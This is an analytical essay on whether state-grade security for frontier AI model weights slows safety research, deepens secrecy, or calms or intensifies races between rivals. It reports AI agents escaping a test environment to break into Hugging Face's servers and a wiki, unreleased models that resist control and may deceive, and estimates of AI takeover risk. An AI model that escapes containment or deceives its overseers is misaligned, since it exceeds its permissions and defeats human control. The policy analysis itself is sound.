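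The parallel with AI is close in one respect, because critics feared that the rules would hold back work on vaccines and treatments and so leave the public more exposed to the diseases the rules were meant to guard against. The research continued, though, and Morse counts more than 400 registered facilities and over 13,000 approved people by the end of 2012. Morse helped to design the first version of the rules in the 1990s, so may be more inclined than most to see them as workable.

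American nuclear weapons laboratories have operated under state-grade security for decades, but the evidence about their productivity is mostly testimony. When two hard drives of secret data went missing at Los Alamos in 2000, Baker and Hamilton reported in *Science and Security* a "devastating effect on the morale and productivity" of the laboratory, but did not measure either. The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* found no overall drop in the number or quality of applicants that year. But more people were turning down jobs, and Asian and Asian-American scientists had almost stopped accepting the most sought-after positions. AI companies, which rely heavily on foreign researchers and compete for them with very high pay, could face the same problem.

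In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos suspended most of the laboratory's work after a laser injured a student and two classified disks appeared to be missing. It later emerged that the disks had never existed. Low-risk activities resumed within about a month, but some of the most hazardous took until February 2005. The laboratory put the cost at $121 million and its government overseers put it at up to $370 million. *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by GAO, the American government's audit office, found neither figure accurate because nobody had recorded how staff spent their time. Almost all the programmes had caught up by the autumn of 2005.

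The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson blames such crackdowns, along with a later change of management, for a lasting decline. *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings* (2011), a summary of Gusterson's article, reports that the scientists' publication output "dropped sharply". Because the drop came after a private consortium took over and publications no longer counted in the government's evaluation of the managers, it is poor evidence about the effects of security.

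Kramer (2013), in *Weapons labs hampered by restrictions on experiments, panel finds*, reported that a 2013 National Research Council review found very high-quality science at the three weapons laboratories, even though excessive rules were stifling experiments. Those rules were mainly about safety. Good research can evidently survive heavy security, but the review could not show how much more the scientists would have done without that security.

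*Science and Security at Risk*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes how the Department of Energy responded to scandals at Los Alamos by imposing strict security measures on all its laboratories, including unclassified ones with quite different needs. An AI company would make the same avoidable mistake if it put every researcher under SL5 rules because a few of them work with dangerous models.

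The best-designed study concerns economists. The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers analyse confidential records, normally only in a secure centre, and officials review the results before release. The bureau and its partners opened 31 of these centres between 1994 and 2019. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) compared economists whose universities gained a centre with similar economists elsewhere. Use of the data more than doubled, and the economists with a centre published about 18 per cent more papers in leading journals.

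People can evidently do first-rate research in a secure enclave, but the same result implies that having to travel to one had kept many of them away. *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2026) adds that the users are mostly established researchers at prestigious universities. An AI company that wanted its junior staff to keep working on safety would need plenty of secure rooms close to their desks. The comparison doesn't show how much the economists would have achieved with unrestricted access, which most AI safety researchers inside companies are used to.

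These cases suggest that state-grade security could plausibly slow safety research seriously but is unlikely to stop it completely. Only the pathogen figures come close to measuring how security rules affect research output, and they differ by more than a factor of two between two diseases under the same law.

### When capabilities research slows down too

A delay to safety research does less harm if dangerous models also arrive later. Suppose a developer is 24 months from a model that could be hard to control, and its safety team completes one unit of work a month. Without new security, the team would complete 24 units before the model exists. State-grade security changes both the team's speed and the date the model arrives.

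| Safety research slows by | Capabilities research slows by | Months until the model exists | Units of safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 26.7 | 18.7 |
| 20% | 20% | 30.0 | 24.0 |
| 10% | 30% | 34.3 | 30.9 |

If security slows safety work by a fraction *s* and capabilities work by a fraction *c*, the amount of safety work done before capabilities reach a given level changes by a factor of (1 − *s*)/(1 − *c*). That amount rises whenever *c* is larger than *s*, however much both slow down. If Braun is right to suspect that safety work suffers more, most companies would be in the first row. A company could move towards the last row by giving safety researchers priority for enclave access and quick approvals, though commercial pressure would push it to favour the teams that build products.

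The calculation assumes that nobody else builds such a model first. If a competitor without the same security would build one in 26 months, the developer in the last row would have done only 23.4 units of safety work by then, slightly less than with no new security. To match the total without new security, it would have to keep the slowdown in safety research below about 8 per cent.

Slower safety research could therefore count for or against state-grade security in the net test. With the test's first set of numbers, the harm from slower research would have to be more than 10 units, instead of 3, to reverse the result. That is equivalent to raising the chance of a disaster as bad as the biological attack by one percentage point. Someone who thinks alignment research is urgent and that SL5 would delay it badly could easily believe the harm is that large.

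Developers could measure much of this instead of guessing. They could give comparable safety and capabilities projects to teams inside and outside an isolated environment, and record the hours each team spends waiting as well as working, which Los Alamos failed to do in 2004. After a few months, they would have a first estimate of *s* and *c*, before anyone committed tens of billions of dollars to a secure data centre.

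## Whether state-grade security deepens secrecy and weakens outside oversight

Deeper secrecy counted for 2 illustrative units in the net test, the least of the three countervailing risks. Some critics of state-grade security would put it much higher. They expect a company that guards its weights like a weapons secret to become equally secretive about everything else, until nobody outside can check what it has built or how it uses it.

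### Guarding a file and withholding information

A company can stop people from copying a model's weights without keeping much else about the model secret. The public needs to know what the model can do, how it behaved in tests, what went wrong and who uses it, and most of that would not help a thief steal the weights. Anthropic, for example, published the uplift scores for Claude Opus 4 in the same month that it tightened its protection of the weights.

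Some facts do help a thief, such as an unfixed software flaw, the layout of a data centre or the names of employees who can reach the weights. A company can withhold those and still publish how many employees have access and which kinds of attacker it cannot stop. A detailed account of how a model helped someone work with a pathogen is a separate case, because publishing it could be dangerous even if nobody could steal the model. A company would withhold that account at SL1 as well as at SL5, so stronger weight security does not cause that secrecy.

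In practice, though, the measures that protect weights from states also tend to restrict information. SL5 would probably require government help, and governments usually let only people they have vetted into the places they protect. A foreign academic or a persistent critic of the company might never get a clearance. Compartments, which limit each employee to one part of the work, reduce what a spy can learn but also what an honest employee can notice. If an intelligence agency warns a company about a planned theft, the company may be unable to tell outsiders why it changed its security, so they would have to take its word that the change was necessary.

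### How much further the protection of research insights reaches

The greatest pressure towards secrecy comes from protecting research insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a 2025 workshop with 20 experts to develop a separate scheme for protecting insights, with five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) matched to the same five classes of attacker. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some are short enough to leak in a conversation at a party. Protecting them therefore means controlling what people say and whom they meet.

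The last column below is an inference from the measures and not a finding of the study.

| Level | Some of the added measures | Likely effect on outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Better detection of intruders on key devices | Almost none |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; protection for whistleblowers | Small, and partly helpful |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords and their own non-disclosure agreements; software that watches for unusual behaviour by staff | Employees see less of the whole and may fear that the company is watching them |
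| ISL4 | Review of publications and social media; reporting of personal relationships; planted false information to trace leaks | The company controls most of what its researchers tell the world |
| ISL5 | Government-style clearances; nobody works in more than one of the top compartments; possibly living quarters on site | Very few people could assess the company's work as a whole |

A company can protect its model weights and its insights at different security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at SL4 but its insights only at ISL2. Protecting insights more strongly than weights would make little sense, because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

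For someone worried about biological weapons, SL4 with ISL2 is close to the natural combination, since a thief can run a stolen model without the insights behind it. The one exception is that some techniques for improving a finished model are cheap enough for a small group to use on a model anyone can download. If such a technique greatly improved a model's help with biology, a company might reasonably guard it without protecting all its research as strictly.

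### What outsiders might no longer see

People learn a great deal about a commercial model by using it. Customers find its faults, academics test it and journalists write about what it does. All of this stops if the company restricts the model to its own staff, as the current SL5 draft would require.

Outsiders would then depend more on employees willing to report problems, and compartments reduce the number who know enough to do so. Suppose 200 employees know about a serious problem and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 87 per cent. If only 20 know, it falls to 18 per cent, and if fear of dismissal also halves each person's willingness to report, it falls to about 10 per cent. These figures are only illustrative because real employees influence one another, but reducing the number who know about a problem can lower the chance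 of a report even more than making them afraid to speak.

A graver fear is that a few executives or officials could use a very capable model against everyone else, for instance to spy on opponents or attack a rival's computers, while security rules keep out anyone who might object. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recognises this danger and recommends that developers of AI that could automate research limit the ability of every insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around the rules on how staff may use the models.

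State-grade security can help restrain a company's executives as well as spies, because a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights applies to both. It also helps prevent theft, which would put the same power in someone else's hands. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders. But this would restrain executives only if someone independent of them reads the results, and the same search could expose an employee who was collecting evidence for a regulator.

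Cost adds to the concentration, because if secure data centres cost tens of billions of dollars, only the richest companies can build them, and any government that helps will probably want influence in return. With the first set of numbers in the net test, the harm from secrecy would have to exceed 9 units to reverse the verdict, equivalent to adding 0.9 percentage points to the chance of a disaster as bad as the biological attack. Someone who takes the danger of an AI-assisted seizure of power seriously could believe the harm is that large, though nobody has a sound basis for estimating it.

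### Plutonium injections and the uses of a secrecy stamp

The American nuclear weapons programme shows how officials can use secrecy rules to protect themselves, not just the weapon. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, without their informed consent, to learn how the body retains it. In April 1947 a memo from the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the programme, told staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

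Most Americans heard about the patients only in 1993, when the journalist Eileen Welsome identified several of them. A presidential advisory committee set out the full record in 1995. In 1997 a bipartisan commission on government secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, argued that the government would guard its important secrets better if it kept fewer secrets overall.

This abuse was possible because the people who had something to hide also decided what was secret, and nobody independent reviewed their decisions. The locks on the plutonium did not cause it. An AI company would find such a secret harder to keep for decades because it has competitors, customers and curious journalists to contend with. The secret would be easier to keep if the company's best models and their test results were classified.

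### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI shows how confidentiality can conflict with outside oversight even at a company whose security is well below state grade. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers: Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact.

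OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company gave few details. It had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Greenblatt also wants SL5 for AI that speeds up AI research, so people can favour both very strong weight security and close contact between companies and outsiders.

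The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang still had access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for recruiting. She opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to the letter, reported it within minutes.

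Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but neither mentions weight security. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that some of the disputed information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) refers to suspected leaks of model designs and notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. Fear of spies may therefore have made the company stricter, but that fear concerned insights and internal discussions rather than model weights.

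The three researchers worry that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak up or to work with outside organisations. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The researchers also complain that the rules were still being written while they did the work, and they ask OpenAI to specify how staff may deal with outside safety groups. Clear rules would also help security, because employees who know what they may share are less likely to accidentally share something they shouldn't.

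Other silences at OpenAI have more ordinary explanations, since embarrassment and deadlines can keep information from the public even without SL5. Its agents also took over a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew about this for months before independent researchers revealed it. Twenty Democratic members of Congress wrote in October that two employees had warned executives, well before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly to keep the models' release on schedule. OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it replied to an earlier letter from Congress in August.

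### Models that never leave the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article by Mills (2026), draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate at the two companies over whether to release future frontier models. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and have struggled to control them in internal tests. Some employees think the best models should be kept for internal use only, and some would stop training new ones altogether. Another idea is to sell products built for particular fields, such as science or mathematics, without giving customers the underlying model.

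The employees' main concern is that the models might deceive people or break rules, not that they might be stolen, so the debate is poor evidence that weight security leads companies to keep models out of public view. It does show that companies keeping models internal and unseen is already a real prospect. State-grade security would give a company another reason to do this, and one it could respectably give in public.

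Withholding a model from release also leaves most of the danger in place. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on unreleased models. For biological misuse, internal use does shut out jailbreakers and ordinary customers, so theft becomes one of the few routes left. A company that withdraws a dangerous model from sale therefore needs better weight security than before, and outsiders have less chance to check whether its security has improved.

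### The case for publishing weights

Advocates of open models would reject the whole arrangement. One prominent advocate is Ben Brooks, who used to lead public policy at Stability AI, a company known for publishing its image models. They think people should not have to rent such an important technology from a handful of companies. If the weights are public, researchers and regulators can examine the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account of it. A hospital or a small firm can adapt the model to its own needs and run it without sending private data to anyone. New companies can compete with the leaders, and no single company can withdraw the technology or change it overnight. In their view, secrecy begins when a developer decides not to publish the weights, and state-grade security makes that decision permanent.

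There is demand for open AI models. Özcan and colleagues report that the programming platform GitHub hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, with growing numbers of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. The French company Mistral presents open models as a way for France to avoid depending on others. Some developers believe that public scrutiny finds more safety problems than internal testing.

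But people can't learn everything they need to know from published weights. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released the weights of Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, so nobody outside the company could see how Meta had judged the model's risks. A closed developer that publishes its tests and lets outsiders check them may be more accountable in that respect.

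Publication is also irreversible. Özcan and colleagues would therefore make models open in proportion to how safe they have been shown to be. Most models could be open, while the few that might help someone make a pandemic weapon would stay closed until someone showed that they would not. This addresses much of the advocates' case about competition and access, but little of their worry about power, because the closed models would be the most powerful ones.

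### Redactions, reviewers and the law

Anthropic's policy shows how a company can keep secrets under supervision. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months and may redact passages to comply with the law, protect its intellectual property, protect the public or respect privacy. It promises to mark every redaction and usually to explain it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so many people could notice if the public version were misleading. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously to more than one recipient, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns.

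Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research and is so heavily redacted that a reader could not judge whether to agree with its conclusions. Anthropic has said that it meets the first condition. Its leaders, its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, decide whether the second applies. The trust can also demand a review at any time and must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company.

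The reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were justified. They may criticise the company freely but may not reveal details such as the model's architecture, cost or size. This is a considerable improvement on the Atomic Energy Commission, where nobody independent reviewed the classified material. Anthropic acknowledges that the arrangement is a voluntary experiment, and the company can change the rules.

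The policy also has a gap on biological risk. Anthropic must report on an internal model that adds significantly to the risks from misaligned AI or automated research, but a large increase in biological ability triggers this duty only if the company releases the model. Anthropic could therefore keep an unreleased model that was dangerous mainly for biology under whatever security it chose and say nothing about it. Requiring reports on biological risk as well would not force the company to reveal anything useful to a thief.

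If a model sits in an SL5 enclave, some evaluators may need clearances. Government bodies such as Britain's AISI are well placed to do such evaluations, and the US National Nuclear Security Administration has already tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting. But clearances take time, and people who hold them often cannot publish what they find. The government also decides who gets them, so a government that was misusing the model could choose compliant inspectors. Developers can limit the problem by asking for clearances only where needed, since evaluators can read test results or send questions to the model through a controlled connection without access to the weights.

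Time may be a bigger obstacle to outside oversight than clearance. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access after the Hugging Face breach, which critics thought was too short. According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. If OpenAI keeps that promise, the evaluators will also become targets for spies and will need some of the same vetting and secure equipment as its staff.

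Laws can require some disclosure. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries cover even models the public never sees, but they go to officials, not the public. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe the kind of material they removed and why.

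The law also protects staff who work on the most serious risks when they report a danger to the authorities or to the right people inside the company. It would not clearly cover someone who took the same concern to METR. Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research organisation LawAI, said of the OpenAI case that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one. That view makes some sense, because a spy could pose as a safety researcher and a well-meaning employee could hand over far too much. A legislature could instead approve a short list of evaluators, hold them to security rules and give employees who report to them the same protection as those who report to a regulator.

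## Whether secure weights intensify or calm a race

Weight security affects how much two rivals stand to gain by beating each other to a powerful model. If the loser can steal the winner's weights, winning brings only a brief advantage and losing does less damage, so neither side has much reason to hurry. Good security would therefore make winning more valuable and losing more damaging. The opposing argument is that theft brings a distant rival close behind the leader, who then can't risk slowing down. In the net test, the race counted as 4 units of harm in one set of numbers and 10 in the other, but if state-grade security calmed the race, that entry would become a benefit of security.

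### When theft shrinks the prize

*Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, a short online post, argues from two extreme cases that each improvement in security makes racing somewhat more attractive. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, and only philanthropists would pay for it. If models were impossible to steal, companies and countries would all race to build AI that matched people in every area, because the first to succeed could dominate the rest.

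In a simple game with illustrative numbers, two evenly matched countries compete to build a decisive model. The winner gets 100 units and the loser gets nothing, unless the loser steals a copy, in which case each gets 50. If the probability of theft is *q*, winning is worth 100 − 50*q* on average and losing is worth 50*q*, so the stakes (the difference between the two) are 100(1 − *q*). Racing raises a country's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, whatever the other country does, but loses it 20 units through spending and accidents. A country therefore races if 25(1 − *q*) is more than 20, that is, if *q* is below 20 per cent.

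The table uses the chances of theft by a state assumed earlier for each security level.

| Security in both countries | Chance of theft | Value of winning | Value of losing | Stakes | Gain from racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 40% | 80 | 20 | 60 | 15 |
| SL4 | 33% | 83.5 | 16.5 | 67 | 16.75 |
| SL5 | 14% | 93 | 7 | 86 | 21.5 |

SL5 is the only level at which a country gains more than it loses by racing. Both countries then race, each still has an even chance of winning, and each ends up 20 units worse off than if both had been careful.

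If one country adopts SL5 and the other stays at SL3, the stakes are 73 units for both. Winning is worth 13 units more to the secure country, and losing is 13 units worse for its rival, so both have the same extra reason to race. The gain from racing is then 18.25 units, still not quite enough to start a race.

The post also notes that OpenAI raised $40 billion to build human-level AI at a time when states could almost certainly have stolen its models, which the argument can't easily explain. Weak security did not deter the investors, who may expect to earn enough before a thief catches up, or may count on customers and data centres that nobody can copy. In the game, this would mean that racing costs less than 20 units. At a cost of 12, for example, both countries race at every security level in the table, so SL5 doesn't start a race that weaker security would have prevented. Higher stakes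 could still make the countries race harder. Governments might also respond differently from investors, since a lasting military advantage matters more to them than a few profitable years.

### When theft creates a close rival

AI safety researchers debated the opposite case in an online exchange. In one scenario, an American company with weak security develops a model for ordinary commercial reasons that speeds up AI research tenfold, and China steals it immediately. The American government then secures the company, but China's research has already accelerated, so the United States races to stay ahead. On this view, strong security will come sooner or later, and it matters whether it comes before a theft of this kind.

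In another scenario from the exchange, the leader needs about eight months at full speed to reach AI far beyond human ability. If its rival has stolen the current model, the leader can count on only five months before the rival might reach that level, even with a fifth of the leader's computing power. Without the theft, the rival would need at least another 12 months to build an equivalent model, so the leader could count on 17 months. It could then devote half its computing power to safety, finish in about 16 months and negotiate in the meantime.

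In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) also treats time as the main resource. The best plan requires strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. In Plan C, a leading company can use only its lead of two to nine months. Greenblatt's guesses at the risk of an AI takeover range from 7 per cent under the best plan to 75 per cent under the worst.

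The same game can represent both arguments. Suppose one country is well ahead, so that racing adds only 5 percentage points to either country's chance of winning. If the rival steals an early model, it catches up, and racing adds 25 points, as before. The chance of this theft is 40 per cent at SL3 and 14 per cent at SL5. The table shows how the chance of a race changes if the countries adopt SL5 now instead of staying at SL3.

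| Starting position | Security of the decisive model if SL5 is not adopted now | Chance of a race if racing costs 20 | Chance of a race if racing costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | SL3 | 0% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Level | SL5 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| One well ahead | SL3 | 0% → 14% | 40% → 14% |
| One well ahead | SL5 | 40% → 14% | 40% → 14% |

Early SL5 makes a race more likely only if racing is expensive and the weights would otherwise stay easy to steal. It makes a race less likely if one country is well ahead and racing is cheap, or if governments would secure the decisive model anyway. Investors fund poorly secured companies, which suggests that racing is cheap enough to be worthwhile, and a government that saw AI as decisive would probably try to protect it. Both points favour the view that early SL5 calms a race, provided that the leader is well ahead.

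The leader must also choose to use its lead for caution. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead. The company would stop making its models more capable once they could take over safety research, then use most of the lead to make them trustworthy. Those who wrote the plan expect something "much less reasonable" to happen in practice.

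The same plan contains an argument for the other side. If Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked American models and ideas, an American slowdown also slows China and is "basically free". Weak security would then let the United States slow down without falling behind. But better security would also slow China, by cutting off the models and ideas it copies, and would leave fewer stolen models that could reach a terrorist group.

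### What rivals can see of each other

A country that steals a model also learns how far its rival has got. One participant in the exchange argued that races get worse when neither side can find this out. If two countries are equally advanced but each sees a 30 per cent chance that the other is well ahead, each invests more as insurance, notices the other doing the same and invests more again. Countries that can count each other's nuclear weapons avoid some of this. The comparison is imperfect because a thief can use a stolen model to build the next one, whereas inspecting a missile doesn't give the inspector a missile.

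Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a mathematical model of a race between *n* teams:

- Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than risk-taking.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins.
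- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0.
- If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), also capped at 1. If every team knows every capability, the leader wins and chooses Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. For two teams and *µ* = 1, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

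| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's | 67% | 42% |

The risk is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, but companies that test their models constantly can hardly avoid knowing their own capabilities. State-grade security is more likely to affect what teams know about each other, particularly if it keeps a model off the market. Between moderate rivals, the chance of disaster rises from 42 to 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability instead of everyone's. But if *µ* is 2 and enmity is 1, the same change lowers it from 42 to 33 per cent. Secrecy can therefore reduce the risk between bitter rivals when skill matters most, but increase it between rivals who might otherwise trust each other.

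The formula Δ/*e* also combines the two arguments about theft. A past theft reduces the leader's lead, while the prospect of a later theft reduces effective enmity, because the loser expects to get a copy. Security increases both the lead and effective enmity. If it raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 and enmity from 0.6 to 0.8, the leader's safety would rise from 50 to 75 per cent. If it raised enmity by the same amount but left the lead at 0.3, safety would fall to 37.5 per cent.

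Commenters in the discussion *AI arms race* objected that developers have their own reasons to build safe systems, since a system usually has to be safe in some respects to work well. One also wanted to add a government regulator that could stop teams from trading safety for speed. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. The model is better at showing that information can either raise or lower the danger of a race than at predicting what two governments will do.

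A country could let its rival examine a model without handing over the weights, for example by letting the rival send the model questions. But the rival would have to trust that it was questioning the most powerful model and that nobody had hidden some of the model's abilities. Nobody in the exchange had a solution, though some hoped new tools for outside access would help.

### Deterrence by sabotage

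In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states restrain one another by threatening sabotage. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state seemed about to gain a decisive lead, rivals would disrupt that state's AI project, first with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. No state would then try for such a lead, because it would expect to fail.

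This kind of deterrence works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. SL5 would make them less vulnerable, since an isolated network keeps out saboteurs as well as thieves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, a dangerously unstable situation. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability requires each side to have enough ability to sabotage the other and enough visibility to know when to do it.

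The proposal also calls for keeping advanced weights away from terrorists. Both aims are possible only if security stops terrorists but leaves leading states some means of access, which suggests SL3 or SL4 rather than SL5.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress comes in small steps, none of which clearly calls for an attack. Rivals may not see the progress, victims may not know who sabotaged them, and a damaged project can start again elsewhere. The saboteur also risks escalation, since the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that theft may keep the gap between countries too small for any of them to dominate.

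A defender of the proposal replied beneath their article that fully automated AI research could serve as a clear red line, because it would take months and rivals could detect it. On this view, stealing weights is arguably sabotage too, since it narrows the gap between rivals. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* adds that no major power would trust a rival's promise to use such AI peacefully, so each would have a strong motive to act.

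The dispute over visibility is the hardest to settle. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state might miss a real breakthrough, or mistake normal work for a threat and attack. Counting chips and data centres probably doesn't reveal how good the models are. If deterrence is already this unreliable, weakening it with SL5 would do less harm. But a government that still relied on sabotage might feel pressure to act before its rival finished building SL5.

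### Whether a biological reason for security is less threatening

Rival states compete over AI that could strengthen their armies or speed up their research, but neither gains if a terrorist group uses a stolen model to start a pandemic, which could kill people in both countries. *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse* leaves misuse out of its argument and concedes that the case for security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about misuse.

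The game suggests that this shared interest extends to a standard around SL4, which would stop most direct thefts by terrorists and have little effect on the rivalry. In the earlier figures, SL4 reduced a non-state group's chance of stealing the weights from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. If both countries moved from SL3 to SL4, the gain from racing would rise only from 15 to 16.75 units, still below the cost of 20. Moving on to SL5 would reduce the group's chance by another half a percentage point but would start the race.

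Such an agreement would do less about models that a state steals and then loses or passes on, and preventing those cases accounted for most of SL5's biological benefit in the earlier example. Two governments can hardly agree on how to guard stolen models when neither admits to having any, but each would still have its own reasons to guard them well.

A rival will probably judge the security measures themselves, not the reasons given for them. Blocking opportunistic thieves and screening DNA orders look like precautions against terrorism, but a secret national project on an isolated network looks like a bid for dominance, even if its managers fear a pandemic. A developer could make its purpose clearer by removing dangerous biological knowledge from its general models and keeping a separate biology model under the heaviest protection. This would work only if a thief couldn't easily restore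 that knowledge to the general models.

Participants in the online exchange also disagreed about how much biological risk should matter to the decision. One considered biological attacks a far smaller danger than extinction caused by AI and gave them almost no weight. Another replied that models already provide some help with biological weapons, and that a weak state or a wealthy group might get what it needed from even brief access.

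### Promises that depend on competitors

A shared interest is easier to act on if each side knows what the other will do. When Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause in February 2026, it kept three narrower commitments that depend on its competitors' conduct:

- **Anthropic leads.** If it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
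- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

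Anthropic's promise about what it will do if it is leading would commit it to using a secure lead to be cautious, and the argument that secure weights calm a race depends on the leader doing this. But secrecy makes the promise harder to apply, because Anthropic needs clear evidence about models that competitors may be hiding. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

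"Highly capable" here refers to automated AI research, so a model that was dangerous only because of its biological capabilities would trigger neither promise to delay. The promise to copy better safeguards does cover biological risk, but if one company spent tens of billions on SL5, others could not follow its example cheaply.

These clauses partly address the fear of pausing alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* estimates that removing any one company would slow the field by less than 10 per cent, because its staff and computing power would move elsewhere. Conditional promises avoid that loss, but if every company waits for evidence that the others have acted, no company has to act first.

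### The United States and China in late 2026

In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino put China's AI industry roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. Anthropic's 2026 paper on the competition says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but that the contest in model quality is closer. The two countries are therefore somewhere between "level" and "one well ahead" in the game. A lead of seven or eight months is within the range that Greenblatt's Plan C assumes, and one well-timed theft could erase most of it.

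The US and Chinese governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to hold a new round of talks on AI safety. Former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) expected the talks to give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That would provide some of what Washington now learns from spies, but it also gives Beijing a reason to reveal little. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the first dialogue took place while President Trump was publicly rejecting restrictions on AI.

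During his state visit in September, President Xi told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account cited in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed that the governments then agreed to a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due in November. Such a channel could be used to warn that a dangerous model had leaked. Neither government announced a standard for protecting weights.

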